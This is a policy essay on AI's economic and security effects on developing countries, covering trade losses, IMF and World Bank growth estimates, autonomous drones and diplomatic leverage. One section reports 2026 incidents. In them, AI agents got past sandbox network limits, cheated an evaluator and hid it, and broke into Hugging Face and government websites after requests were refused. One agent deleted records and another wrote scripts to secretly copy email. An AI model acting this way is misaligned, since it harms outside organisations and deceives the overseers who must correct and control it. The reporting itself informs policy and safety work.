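Many people in sub-Saharan Africa lack the electricity and internet connections they would need to use AI. *Unlocking the Potential*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), reports that around 670 million people worldwide have no electricity and that 85% of them live in the region. About 35 million people there gain access each year, but because the population is also growing, the number without electricity falls by only 5 million. At that pace, connecting the remaining 570 million would take more than a century. Only 38% of people in Africa used the internet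 in 2024, compared with 68% worldwide.

Some uses of AI can get around these shortages. Mobile networks cover 86% of the region's population, and a farmer can ask for advice by voice call or text message on a basic phone charged once a week at the market. But a hospital needs a steadier power supply to run electronic records. Within one low-income country, advice by text message might become common in two or three years, while AI agents in government offices might take twenty.

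### Effects that arrive through trade

Poor infrastructure delays a country's own use of AI but does not slow adoption by its foreign customers and competitors. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain why this matters in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021).

Labour-saving technology lets firms produce the same output with fewer workers. As firms around the world adopt it, demand for labour falls relative to demand for capital and technology. Rich countries own most of the capital and technology, while many poor countries mainly have cheap labour to sell, either directly, as call centres do, or through goods such as shirts.

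If machines can cheaply do the work that a poor country exports, foreign buyers will pay less for it wherever it comes from, while imported fuel and medicine may cost as much as before. The country's terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, would then get worse. Its people could work the same hours and be able to buy less from abroad.

Some of the work may also move back to rich countries. Companies put up with distance, time zones and tariffs because wages abroad are low. Once wages make up only a small part of the cost, companies have less reason to do so.

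A hypothetical example shows how lower prices and lost business combine. Suppose a country sells 100 million hours of call handling a year at $12 an hour, earning $1.2 billion. An AI service then offers the equivalent of an hour's work for $6. The call centres match that price but still lose half their business as customers move the work back to their own countries. The country would then sell 50 million hours at $6 and earn $300 million, a quarter of what it earned before, even if nobody there ever used AI.

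A government could tax the winners from automation to help the losers within its own country, but this is much harder across borders. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with software, the Philippine government has to support the unemployed workers but cannot tax the bank's savings. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore call for changes to global economic rules as well as domestic policy. They also apply their argument to resource-saving technology, which would hurt countries that export natural resources.

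This argument is theoretical, and other forces could outweigh the ones it describes. Low wages offer some protection, because a company saves more by automating a $30-an-hour job than a $3-an-hour one. In line with this, the World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones. Lower prices can also increase demand. If software becomes much cheaper to write, companies may order more of it, and Indian programmers working with AI could win some of the new contracts.

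The mechanism doesn't require AGI, though more capable AI would extend the same pressure from call handlers to accountants, programmers and analysts.

### Outsourced jobs so far

South Asia offers the clearest sign that AI is already affecting developing countries through trade. The World Bank reports that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is reshaping jobs there, especially at firms with strong links to the world economy. This pattern suggests that the effects don't come mainly from local adoption, although firms that export may also adopt AI sooner.

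However, the World Bank also finds that employment in developing countries has risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true because a sector's total includes firms that serve customers at home, whose growth can hide losses among exporters. A growing industry can also hire fewer beginners while keeping its experienced staff.

News from Indian technology companies is gloomier but harder to interpret. In April 2026 the American software company Oracle announced that it had cut roughly 11,000 to 12,000 jobs in India, almost half its workforce there, according to The Indian Express' *AI may not take away many jobs in countries like India*. The cuts were part of a global restructuring, made while Oracle was spending billions on AI and cloud computing. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said that hiring in the industry had slowed because money for new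 employees was going to AI and data centres instead.

If Vembu is right, some of these jobs are disappearing because AI is expensive, not because it can do the work. The difference matters to an Indian labour ministry because hiring could recover if companies spent less on data centres, but a job that an AI agent has taken over probably won't come back. One company's cuts and one founder's opinion aren't enough to establish how many jobs are being lost for each reason.

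Total employment is also a slow indicator. A call centre in the Philippines loses staff all the time, so it can shrink for a year or two by not replacing them. The first signs would probably be less hiring and lower prices in renewed contracts with foreign clients. A government could ask its largest exporters for both figures every quarter, which would take one official a few days.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, warned that AI could close off "a promising route to middle-class employment" in call centres and in entry-level software, finance and business jobs. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, was less worried earlier, noting that white-collar work is a limited share of Indian employment. But that share is a poor guide to the damage, because an industry with few of a country's jobs can still earn much of the foreign currency that pays for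 its imports.

### What the IMF and the World Bank estimated

Schindler and colleagues estimate that, under current conditions, AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by only 0.2% in total over the next decade. GDP would rise by 0.4%, because higher productivity would also attract investment. Schindler called this "a rounding error" in CNA's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve*. With better infrastructure and much wider use of AI, the gains could reach 2.1% for productivity and 4% for GDP, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

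Their method multiplies three numbers for each sector: the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms or workers who use it, and the cost saving on each affected task. They then weight each sector by its gross output relative to GDP and add up the results. Suppose AI can help with 20% of a sector's tasks, 10% of its firms use AI, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%. The sector's productivity would then rise by 0.6% (20% × 10% × 30%). If 30% of firms used it, the gain would be 1.8%.

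All three numbers are low in the region. About 77% of jobs have little exposure to AI, mostly because so many people work in farming and informal services. Fewer than 10% of people use AI, judging by activity on Windows computers. The assumed savings in agriculture are about a third of those elsewhere. The higher estimate relaxes these assumptions. Faster adoption adds 0.8 percentage points to productivity, larger gains in agriculture add another 0.8, and use in more sectors adds 0.3.

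Schindler and colleagues do not model AGI in either estimate. They measure exposure by comparing the abilities each job requires with what current AI can do. They acknowledge that AI's capabilities could change quickly, and that AI might also speed up scientific discovery, which their method leaves out. The low estimate is, in their words, a "current-conditions diagnostic rather than a forecast". The 0.2% figure is therefore not evidence that policy on superintelligence can wait.

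The method also holds wages and prices constant, but in Korinek and Stiglitz's argument the harm spreads through changes in wages and prices. In a separate analysis, the IMF team estimated that letting prices adjust and workers and capital move between sectors would reduce growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, an effect it called limited. Over ten years, though, the loss adds up to about one percentage point, which is more than the whole gain under current conditions and about a quarter of the 4% gain in GDP. The loss would presumably be smaller if few people in the region used AI, and it varies a lot between countries. Even so, the low estimate is too small to be confident that the overall effect would be positive.

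The World Bank is more hopeful. It says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments improve electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth*. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries.

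These percentages describe generative AI. The World Bank acknowledges that the size of AI's effects will depend on whether the technology spreads to manual tasks. A robot that could pick fruit cheaply would put far more than 4.5% of jobs at risk, though it would have to be very cheap to compete with a farm labourer in Malawi. The Bank treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity, which spreads through the whole economy over years and needs other investments to be useful. Its glossary defines AI agents and frontier models but not AGI or superintelligence.

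### AI as a supply of missing expertise

Advanced AI could also help developing countries more than rich ones, because poor countries have the greatest shortage of what it can supply. A country that needs thousands more doctors may take a generation to train them. If AI can do part of a doctor's work safely, patients benefit much sooner.

The World Bank describes three ways AI could change work in poor economies. AI can take over the hardest tasks in an occupation, so people with less training can enter it. It can move a task to another occupation, as when a nurse screens medical images that previously had to wait for a specialist. It can also help people do their existing jobs better, for example by preparing lessons for a teacher.

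There is evidence for each of these gains. In a large Kenyan study cited by Schindler and colleagues, an AI tool that advised clinicians reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 visits. In another study, farmers who received AI-supported advice by text message had 16.6% higher yields and 23% higher incomes over one season than a matched comparison group, though some of that difference may be because keener farmers were more likely to use the service. In Ghana, according to the World Bank, pupils who used Rori, a text-message mathematics tutor, for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year of learning over eight months. The tutor cost about five dollars per pupil.

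Trade can also work in a poor country's favour, because a country gains when its imports become cheaper. Many of the poorest countries export oil, crops or minerals and pay heavily for foreign engineers, lawyers and medical specialists. Chad, an oil exporter, has no large outsourcing industry to lose, and its terms of trade would improve if AI made expert advice almost free and the price of oil held up. Korinek and Stiglitz's mechanism is most dangerous for countries that sell work AI makes cheap, so the Philippines is at greater risk than Chad.

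More capable AI would strengthen this case. Present systems can help a nurse read a scan, but an AI that matched good professionals in every non-physical occupation could design a district's water system, audit its accounts and teach its secondary school students. A rich country that already has engineers and auditors would gain less from each additional one. On this view, poor countries would benefit if AGI arrived early, and their governments should hurry to make sure people can use it.

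The main weakness of the optimistic case is that few researchers have measured outcomes. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Kenyan study counted errors, but reducing errors doesn't help a patient whose clinic has run out of medicine. Tools can also fail when they are used in a new country. One used in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on medical practice in high-income countries. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth or better services at scale is hard to find.

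The evidence for large trade losses is no stronger than the evidence for large gains, but the losses depend less on local conditions. A call centre can lose its largest client because of a decision made abroad. To benefit from AI, a clinic needs a working phone or computer, a tool that understands local patients, and staff who trust it. Some benefits, such as better weather forecasts or new drugs, come from abroad without local effort, but most depend on things that the poorest countries still have to build.

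### An illustration of when to start

Suppose a country needs six years to set up an AI regulator and build a reliable power supply. If it starts in 2027, it will be ready in 2033. If it waits until 2032, it will be ready in 2038. The AI capability it fears or wants arrives in 2028 on an early forecast and 2047 on a late one, and then takes either two or ten years to affect the country. The 2028 and 2047 dates are the ends of the forecast range, and the other numbers are invented.

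| Capability exists | Time to spread | Effects arrive | Latest start to be ready | Unprepared years if it starts in 2027 | Unprepared years if it starts in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 2030 | 2024 | 3 | 8 |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 2032 | 0 | 0 |
| 2047 | 2 years | 2049 | 2043 | 0 | 0 |
| 2047 | 10 years | 2057 | 2051 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting five years does harm only if the capability comes early and spreads quickly. In that case the country cannot be fully ready in time, even if it starts now, but starting now would shorten the unprepared period by five years. If the capability comes early but spreads slowly, a country that starts in 2032 would be ready just in time, with no room for delays. Under the late forecast, waiting five years does no harm.

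Waiting could still cost more than starting now. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance of the early, fast case, and that each of five unprepared years would then cost $200 million, waiting has an expected cost of $100 million (10% × 5 × $200 million). Starting now makes sense if doing the work five years earlier costs less than that, including the value of other uses of the staff and money.

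The calculation gives different results for the power supply and the regulator. Schindler and colleagues report that 78% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have routine power cuts and lose an average of 8.4% of annual sales to them. Reliable electricity would therefore pay off in every row of the table, and even if AI stopped improving now. A data centre might help finance it, because a large customer with a long contract can persuade investors to build a power plant. But the data centre could also take electricity that homes and firms already need.

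An AI regulator is harder to justify, because its staff might have to come from the data protection office. The government could start with the slowest steps, such as passing a law and training two or three people, and decide in 2029 whether to hire the rest of the staff. That would cost little and keep most of the benefit of starting early, as long as the later steps are quick.

The same country may also belong in different rows for different parts of its economy. AI may take ten years or more to change work on its farms. But AI could affect its call centres within two years of the capability appearing, because their customers are abroad, where power is already reliable and no regulator would stop them from automating. If AI can already handle most of the calls, it makes no difference to the people who now answer them whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2047.

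## Where autonomous software and weapons already reach developing countries

Forecasts of AGI matter less to a government if autonomous AI systems are already operating on its computers or in its wars. In 2026, AI agents belonging to American companies repeatedly accessed systems that nobody had told them to access, including government websites in several countries. Drones have become common in African and Middle Eastern wars, and a few types may be able to choose their own targets.

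### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents on cybersecurity tasks in closed environments meant to keep runs separate. The agents got past the network restrictions, passed messages between runs, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United Nations panel that also wrote the preliminary report.

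According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the incident involved around 1,200 agents. Between 30% and 40% of their test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, then behaved as if a scorer would read their working and mark them down for it. They broke into Hugging Face to find out how that scorer worked, but it did not exist. A minority declined to take part, calling the attack unethical and outside the scope of their task.

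The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified from its models.

Between July and September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents from evaluations in which someone had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* (Conger, Swanson and Kang) reports that agents from Meta and Google have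 misbehaved too, and that in every case the makers found out only afterwards. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed unauthorised behaviour that included attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

The totals are less reliable than the individual cases. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, or about 340, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The centre tracks incidents that people report, so publicity about Hugging Face may explain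 some of the rise. Most of the incidents were presumably far less serious than the July break-in, given how many there were.

### Government websites abroad

Most of the activity that OpenAI later reviewed came from agents answering research questions during training and evaluation, not from hacking tests. Many of the questions were about official statistics, and the agents went to government websites because these are authoritative. When a site refused a request, some agents looked for another way to get access.

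The best-documented case is in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on government spending on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. When it could not get them by the normal route, it exploited a weakness in a Medicare statistics service and reached internal files, though no individual patient records, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. OpenAI knew about this by mid-August and told Australia on 10 September. Its agents also visited a United Nations website more than 16,500 times between April and June, bypassing a filter against automated copying, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, gli agenti AI hanno colpito anche siti del governo USA*.

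Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used the records of a public service that scans web addresses to reconstruct what agents had been doing. It found 6,467 scans with significant evidence of agent-like activity between November 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). One agent looking for a photograph in the University of New Mexico's digital library sent about 80 requests that probed the site for common weaknesses.

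The earliest confirmed case in these records comes from Thailand, a developing country. On 6 March an agent requested data from the country's Office of the Narcotics Control Board, failed, and tried a series of workarounds until it got a result. YAC News, which is not a strong source, does not report that the agent reached anything confidential. None of the intrusion attempts that Transluce identified appears to have worked.

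A second developing country may be affected. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAIの学習中AI、政府統計サイトの認可を破りデータ取得 試験用の暗号資産も無断使用* (2026) describes an OpenAI model in training that was looking for the number of hospital beds in an unnamed country. When the government's statistics site refused the request, the model got past the authorisation check and took the data. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations but generally withholds their names to protect them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Transluce also found activity it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), so other developers' agents may be doing the same.

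As of mid-November 2026, no public report identifies a system in a developing country that an escaped agent breached. Several governments and one company may know of an unreported case.

National borders didn't limit any of these agents, because an agent researching hospital beds can end up on the website of any health ministry that has one. Agents can also affect developing countries through shared software. Developers in Lagos and Hanoi download code from the same public libraries as developers in San Francisco, so a malicious package like the one Anthropic's model uploaded could end up on their machines too.

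### What the United Nations panel concluded

The panel's brief, published on 21 September 2026, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for a while in July under the panel's definition, but not under the stricter one, because it could still stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell seems to have had the looser sense in mind when he told a summit in India in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening.

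The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The more obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not improving as fast as capabilities. The graver one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says people could lose control of a system if it has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it and faces no outside obstacles. In his view, a real system met all three conditions in the summer of 2026.

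The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It does not take this uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

If the problem was careless security, AI companies can isolate their test systems better, and another government's statistics office mainly has to fix the weaknesses in its own website. If the problem is how companies train agents, better isolation may stop working once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them. The July break-in fits both explanations, since the agents needed both a gap in the network and a reason to go through it.

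Some critics dislike how people describe the incident. Social Europe's article argues that the agents never set their own goals, because everything they did served a task people had given them. *Don't Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects that words like "rogue" direct investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from decisions by the company's managers. Both objections concern blame more than danger. An agent that damages a hospital's records while carrying out an assigned task does as much harm as one pursuing its own goal.

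Blame still matters to a victim who wants answers or compensation. A United States Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face incident. Even California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, complains that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A Thai agency would have more trouble getting documents from OpenAI.

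The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company can spread to other organisations and countries. It adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A small country therefore has a practical reason to join a system for sharing incident reports. Its server logs might contain useful evidence, and it would receive warnings based on other members' logs. The panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle incident reports but makes no recommendations.

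### Whether developing countries are more exposed

An agent researching a question is probably less likely to visit a country's websites if the country publishes few statistics online, but people there are also less likely to notice if it does. Australia has far more cybersecurity staff than most developing countries, yet it appears to have learned about the June access from OpenAI's email in September. A statistics office with one part-time administrator might never find out. The lack of known breaches in poor countries is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

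An agent can also do harm without breaking into a system. OpenAI's notices cover cases where its models may have made an online service less available, and what it calls agent spam, where agents post material on other people's sites that someone then has to clean up. A burst of automated requests that a large American agency would hardly notice could take a small ministry's website offline for a morning.

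Preparedness varies widely among developing countries. In its 2024 cybersecurity index, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda in the top tier alongside the United States. The index mostly scores laws, institutions and training, so a high score does not show how well a country would cope during an attack. The agency also counted 139 countries with a national team for responding to computer incidents, leaving about 55 without one. OpenAI warned Australia through a public contact address for reporting security flaws, but a company might not know whom to write to in a country with no response team.

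Deliberate attacks by people using AI are, for now, a better documented threat than AI agents that escape human control. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese hacking group had used its Claude models for about nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. People chose those targets, so this was not a loss of control, but defending a database against an escaped agent would take much the same work.

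Nobody has a reliable count of such attacks on banks and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Many also do not report attacks, as the South African regulator found.

The AI models are also learning to use social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people to get access. In August the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if a bank has fixed every flaw in its software, its defences still depend on how well it has trained the clerks who answer messages.

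Developing countries also acquire AI agents by buying them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI is uncertain why it wrote them. A ministry might well buy an assistant to handle its correspondence, and would then face this kind of risk in ordinary use, even without a hacker.

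India's central bank published draft guidance on 24 June proposing that banks and other regulated firms classify their models by how autonomous they are and what actions they can take. It also calls for people to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. The United Nations panel's preliminary report supports that caution, warning that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Telling an agent to stop might therefore not be enough, so a bank needs a switch that cuts off the agent's access to accounts.

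### Drones, targeting software and autonomous weapons

The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so its brief is of little help to a defence ministry. Military evidence is also harder to interpret, because reports often use "AI weapon" or "drone" for systems that differ greatly in which decisions they leave to people.

With a remotely piloted drone, someone watches the video and decides when to fire. Targeting software proposes targets for an officer to approve or reject, though an officer with only a few seconds for each may approve nearly all of them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. A drone that strikes coordinates someone entered before launch is not autonomous in this sense, even though nobody steers it, because a person chose the target.

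Abungu and colleagues write that various militaries have already deployed lethal autonomous weapons. However, their first example, the Gospel, is Israeli targeting software that helps officers identify and attack targets. They also mention Israeli drone swarms in Gaza in 2021 and Russian drones in Ukraine in 2022, but they don't say whether a person or a machine chose the targets in either case.

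Libya is the most cited case. In 2021 the United Nations experts who monitor the country's arms embargo reported that forces there had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The experts described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in Libya or killed anyone. Their report is good evidence that a weapon capable of autonomy reached an African war, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it autonomously.

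Evidence from other African wars shows that drones are spreading, but not that they choose targets. Abungu and colleagues cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and weapons to the warring sides in Sudan, and reports that China supplied them to the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the Sahel, the armies of Mali and Burkina Faso fly Turkish drones, and jihadist groups have dropped explosives from small commercial ones.

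Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Investigators can often identify a drone from its wreckage, but they may not be able to tell whether a person gave the final order to attack. The manufacturer may exaggerate what the drone can do, and the army that used it may prefer to keep quiet.

Armed groups' use of AI raises the same difficulty. Before the Security Council's counter-terrorism meeting on 11 September 2026, Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that speakers would probably concentrate on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and planning attacks. This shows that officials are worried, but militants can write propaganda with a chatbot and pilot drones themselves without using autonomous weapons.

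### How autonomy could make wars worse

Abungu and colleagues base their military argument on how often developing countries are already at war. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues expect highly capable AI to make such wars more frequent, larger and more destructive.

Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers face less public anger, so they may be more willing to fight. Weapons that aim themselves let unskilled people carry out attacks that used to require training, and let a small group attack on a large scale. Machines can work longer than soldiers can, and in smoke or toxic substances. Attackers who are far away and hard to identify may strike more often. If both sides automate their decisions, one mistaken attack could set off a rapid series of counterattacks that harms many civilians before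 anyone intervenes. Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, later, with designing biological weapons.

Autonomy lets an armed group attack with more drones than it has pilots. Suppose a group has ten pilots, each of whom can fly one drone at a time. It can attack with only ten drones at once, however many it owns. If the drones can find targets themselves, the number is limited by money instead. At $1,000 per drone, the group could launch 100 for $100,000. Autonomy can also weaken the opposing army's defences. An army can often stop a piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but an autonomous drone may not need one. Both sides in a war therefore have a strong reason to want autonomy, whatever they think of AI in general.

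Some steps in the argument are less certain. Fewer military deaths could make a government more willing to send forces abroad, but the effect is harder to predict in a civil war, where the fighting is at home and civilians die in any case. Autonomous weapons might also help a government more than the rebels and shorten some wars. Abungu and colleagues explain how the damage could happen but do not measure the size of each effect.

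Abungu and colleagues argue that armies and rebel groups in these countries can get such weapons without building them. They are answering the common objection that these groups lack the necessary knowledge and computing resources. Foreign powers with an interest in a conflict already arm one side or the other, as in Sudan and Congo. Fighters can also adapt commercial products or buy from smugglers, which already happens with AI-enabled drones. Prices also tend to fall, as they did for earlier drones.

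This is a good reply to the claim that such weapons will not arrive. The fighting in Libya supports it, since it involved a Turkish-made weapon that no Libyan force had to invent. The reply is less convincing about how many weapons there will be, because someone still has to supply training, spare parts, batteries and software updates, and a foreign backer can stop doing so. A rebel group without a government behind it might acquire 20 autonomous drones but be unable to keep 200 working, so a lack of skills would limit the scale of its attacks without preventing them.

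Compute is probably an even smaller obstacle than the reply suggests. Frontier models need data centres, but a drone that only has to recognise a truck needs just a small onboard chip. Autonomous weapons are therefore a more immediate danger than Abungu and colleagues' title implies, and that danger depends less on highly capable AI.

### Autonomy without superintelligence

A general in Niger can worry about autonomous drones while believing that AGI is decades away or will never come. Even if every frontier AI company stopped improving its models tomorrow, manufacturers could still make drones cheaper and put existing software in them. Conversely, a Kargu-2 drone in Libya is not evidence that machines will one day surpass people at nearly everything.

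The 2026 agent incidents are more relevant to superintelligence, because the United Nations panel examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious failures in more capable agents. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* discusses how far the incidents support the claim that such systems may become difficult to control. They provide some support, since agents with limited abilities got past their restrictions and their makers were slow to notice. They provide much less evidence about agents that do not exist yet, and none about when those might arrive.

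Public debate tends to treat autonomous software and weapons as one subject. In his speech opening the General Assembly's debate in September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for safeguards on the most advanced AI and for a future without killer robots, ITWeb reported. A government can agree with both and still give the work to different people. The cyber response team and whoever writes vendor contracts should handle software agents, while weapons are a job for the defence ministry, customs and the diplomats in treaty talks. Kenya, where so many payments run through mobile phones, might put most of its effort into agents, while Mali has more reason to find out which drones are crossing its borders and whether its army can still jam them.

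## Whether developing countries can influence how advanced AI is built

Jamming drones and securing bank accounts are worth the money even if a country cannot influence the AI that others build. Months of AI diplomacy are harder to justify, because they help only if the country can change what the companies or their governments do. In their 2023 paper on whether "apparent bystanders" could shape the outcome, Abungu and colleagues challenged the common assumption that such countries cannot.

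### How the path might run through a developing country

Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe covers the United States, China and Europe. Abungu and colleagues think this leaves a gap, because someone could build dangerous AI elsewhere, or with help from elsewhere. They take it as plausible that a system could cause a catastrophe if it outperformed the best humans at demanding tasks, made and carried out its own plans, and had strategic awareness, meaning roughly that it understood what it could gain from having power over people. They make four claims about why countries such as India and Brazil might affect whether that happens.

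The first claim is that companies or governments could train such a system in developing countries. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and one of its AI machines, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Foreign companies could also use data centres that they own or rent in developing countries. Training can happen far from users because it does not require a constant exchange of data with them, although American companies had so far preferred to do it at home. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough for an AI supercomputer, which then meant 10 megawatts or more. That threshold is now far too low for frontier models. A machine like AIRAWAT would be of little use to a frontier company today, but Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of capacity in India over ten years, and data centres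 of that size could be useful.

Engineers could also turn an open-weight model into a more dangerous one. Abungu and colleagues describe Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4, used as a judge, scored Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests showed that such imitators had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and contained much less of its knowledge. Another model, Orca, did better after training on a larger set of answers with explanations. India ranked second in the world for AI talent in 2023, so its engineers could probably do this kind of work.

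The third claim is that a government can have some control over one step in building a model by regulating the work of the people who judge the model's answers during training. Many of these workers live in Kenya, Uganda and India.

Developing countries have also used diplomacy to help design international institutions. For example, the Non-Aligned Movement pressed for fairer treatment of states without nuclear weapons at reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Abungu and colleagues expect developing countries to have similar influence if international rules become an important way to make AI safe.

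In the first two claims, a country matters because something dangerous could happen inside it, which gives it little power over anyone else. The Indian government could stop a laboratory in Bengaluru from building a dangerous model, but it could not stop one in California. India might still get something in return for policing its own laboratories, since a treaty on training runs would do little for the United States if companies could move them to India.

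The evidence also comes from very few countries. Much of it is about India and Singapore, and Singapore is a high-income country. The AI index that ranked India highly for talent placed South Africa 55th overall, Nigeria 60th and Kenya 62nd, which was last. Abungu and colleagues concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies' training runs, wherever these take place, and that overseeing fine-tuning requires well-resourced agencies, which most developing countries lack. They leave open what position developing countries should take on highly capable AI, and they say that preventing a catastrophe from it is not obviously the most important problem to work on.

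### Markets, workers and minerals

A government can refuse to let a company serve its people until the company meets certain conditions. Brazil showed in 2024 that this can work against an American technology firm. Its Supreme Court blocked the social network X for over a month, until the company paid its fines, named a legal representative and complied with orders to suspend accounts. Brazil has over 200 million people and a court willing to block a service many of them used. If Malawi blocked a chatbot, the company that makes it might hardly notice, and Malawian nurses would lose a tool.

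Even India, which accounts for more of Claude's use than any country except the United States, would have trouble using its market to make AI training safer. Companies can change a product for one country and sell the old version everywhere else. A ban on sales also would not affect models that are not yet on sale, such as some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was training and testing them. India would have to make access to its market depend on how a company trains its models, and find a way to check how they were trained.

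Governments could also make it more expensive to train models with human feedback. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages and taxes for data labelling, along with psychological support for workers who have to read disturbing material. They cite reports of Kenyan labellers earning $13 to $16 a day. If a company employed 5,000 people at $16 a day for 250 days a year, doubling their pay would add $20 million, less than a hundredth of one percent of the $320 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2025. They acknowledge that the leading companies may be able to absorb such costs.

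The proposal could also make models less safe. Human feedback is one of the main ways developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, and a company might use less of it to save money. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies would have to pay because they would not want to release badly misaligned models, but companies could use alternatives such as feedback from another AI. Higher wages would clearly benefit the workers, which is a better reason to raise them. But a contractor that already employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India could respond to a new Kenyan law by hiring in Uganda and India instead.

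Data gives large countries somewhat more bargaining power. Abungu and colleagues think companies might agree to train models in India if Indian law made this a condition of using Indian data, because there is too much of it to ignore. A country of two million people with little digital text in its language could not make the same demand.

Minerals seem to offer more leverage, because AI hardware needs metals that a few countries mine. The Democratic Republic of Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. In 2025 it suspended exports and then set quotas, and the price rose sharply. So a mining country can make its buyers pay more, but it is much less clear that it could change how AI is built. Congo's cobalt goes mostly to refiners in China, several steps away from any AI company, and metals are a small part of the cost of a data centre. Congo would have to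 persuade the refiners' customers, or their governments, that it would keep restricting exports until an AI company changed its safety tests. The government would probably run short of money before that happened. Indonesia's ban on exporting raw nickel did bring in foreign smelters, which suggests that minerals are better for attracting industry than for influencing how others use them.

### Sites for data centres

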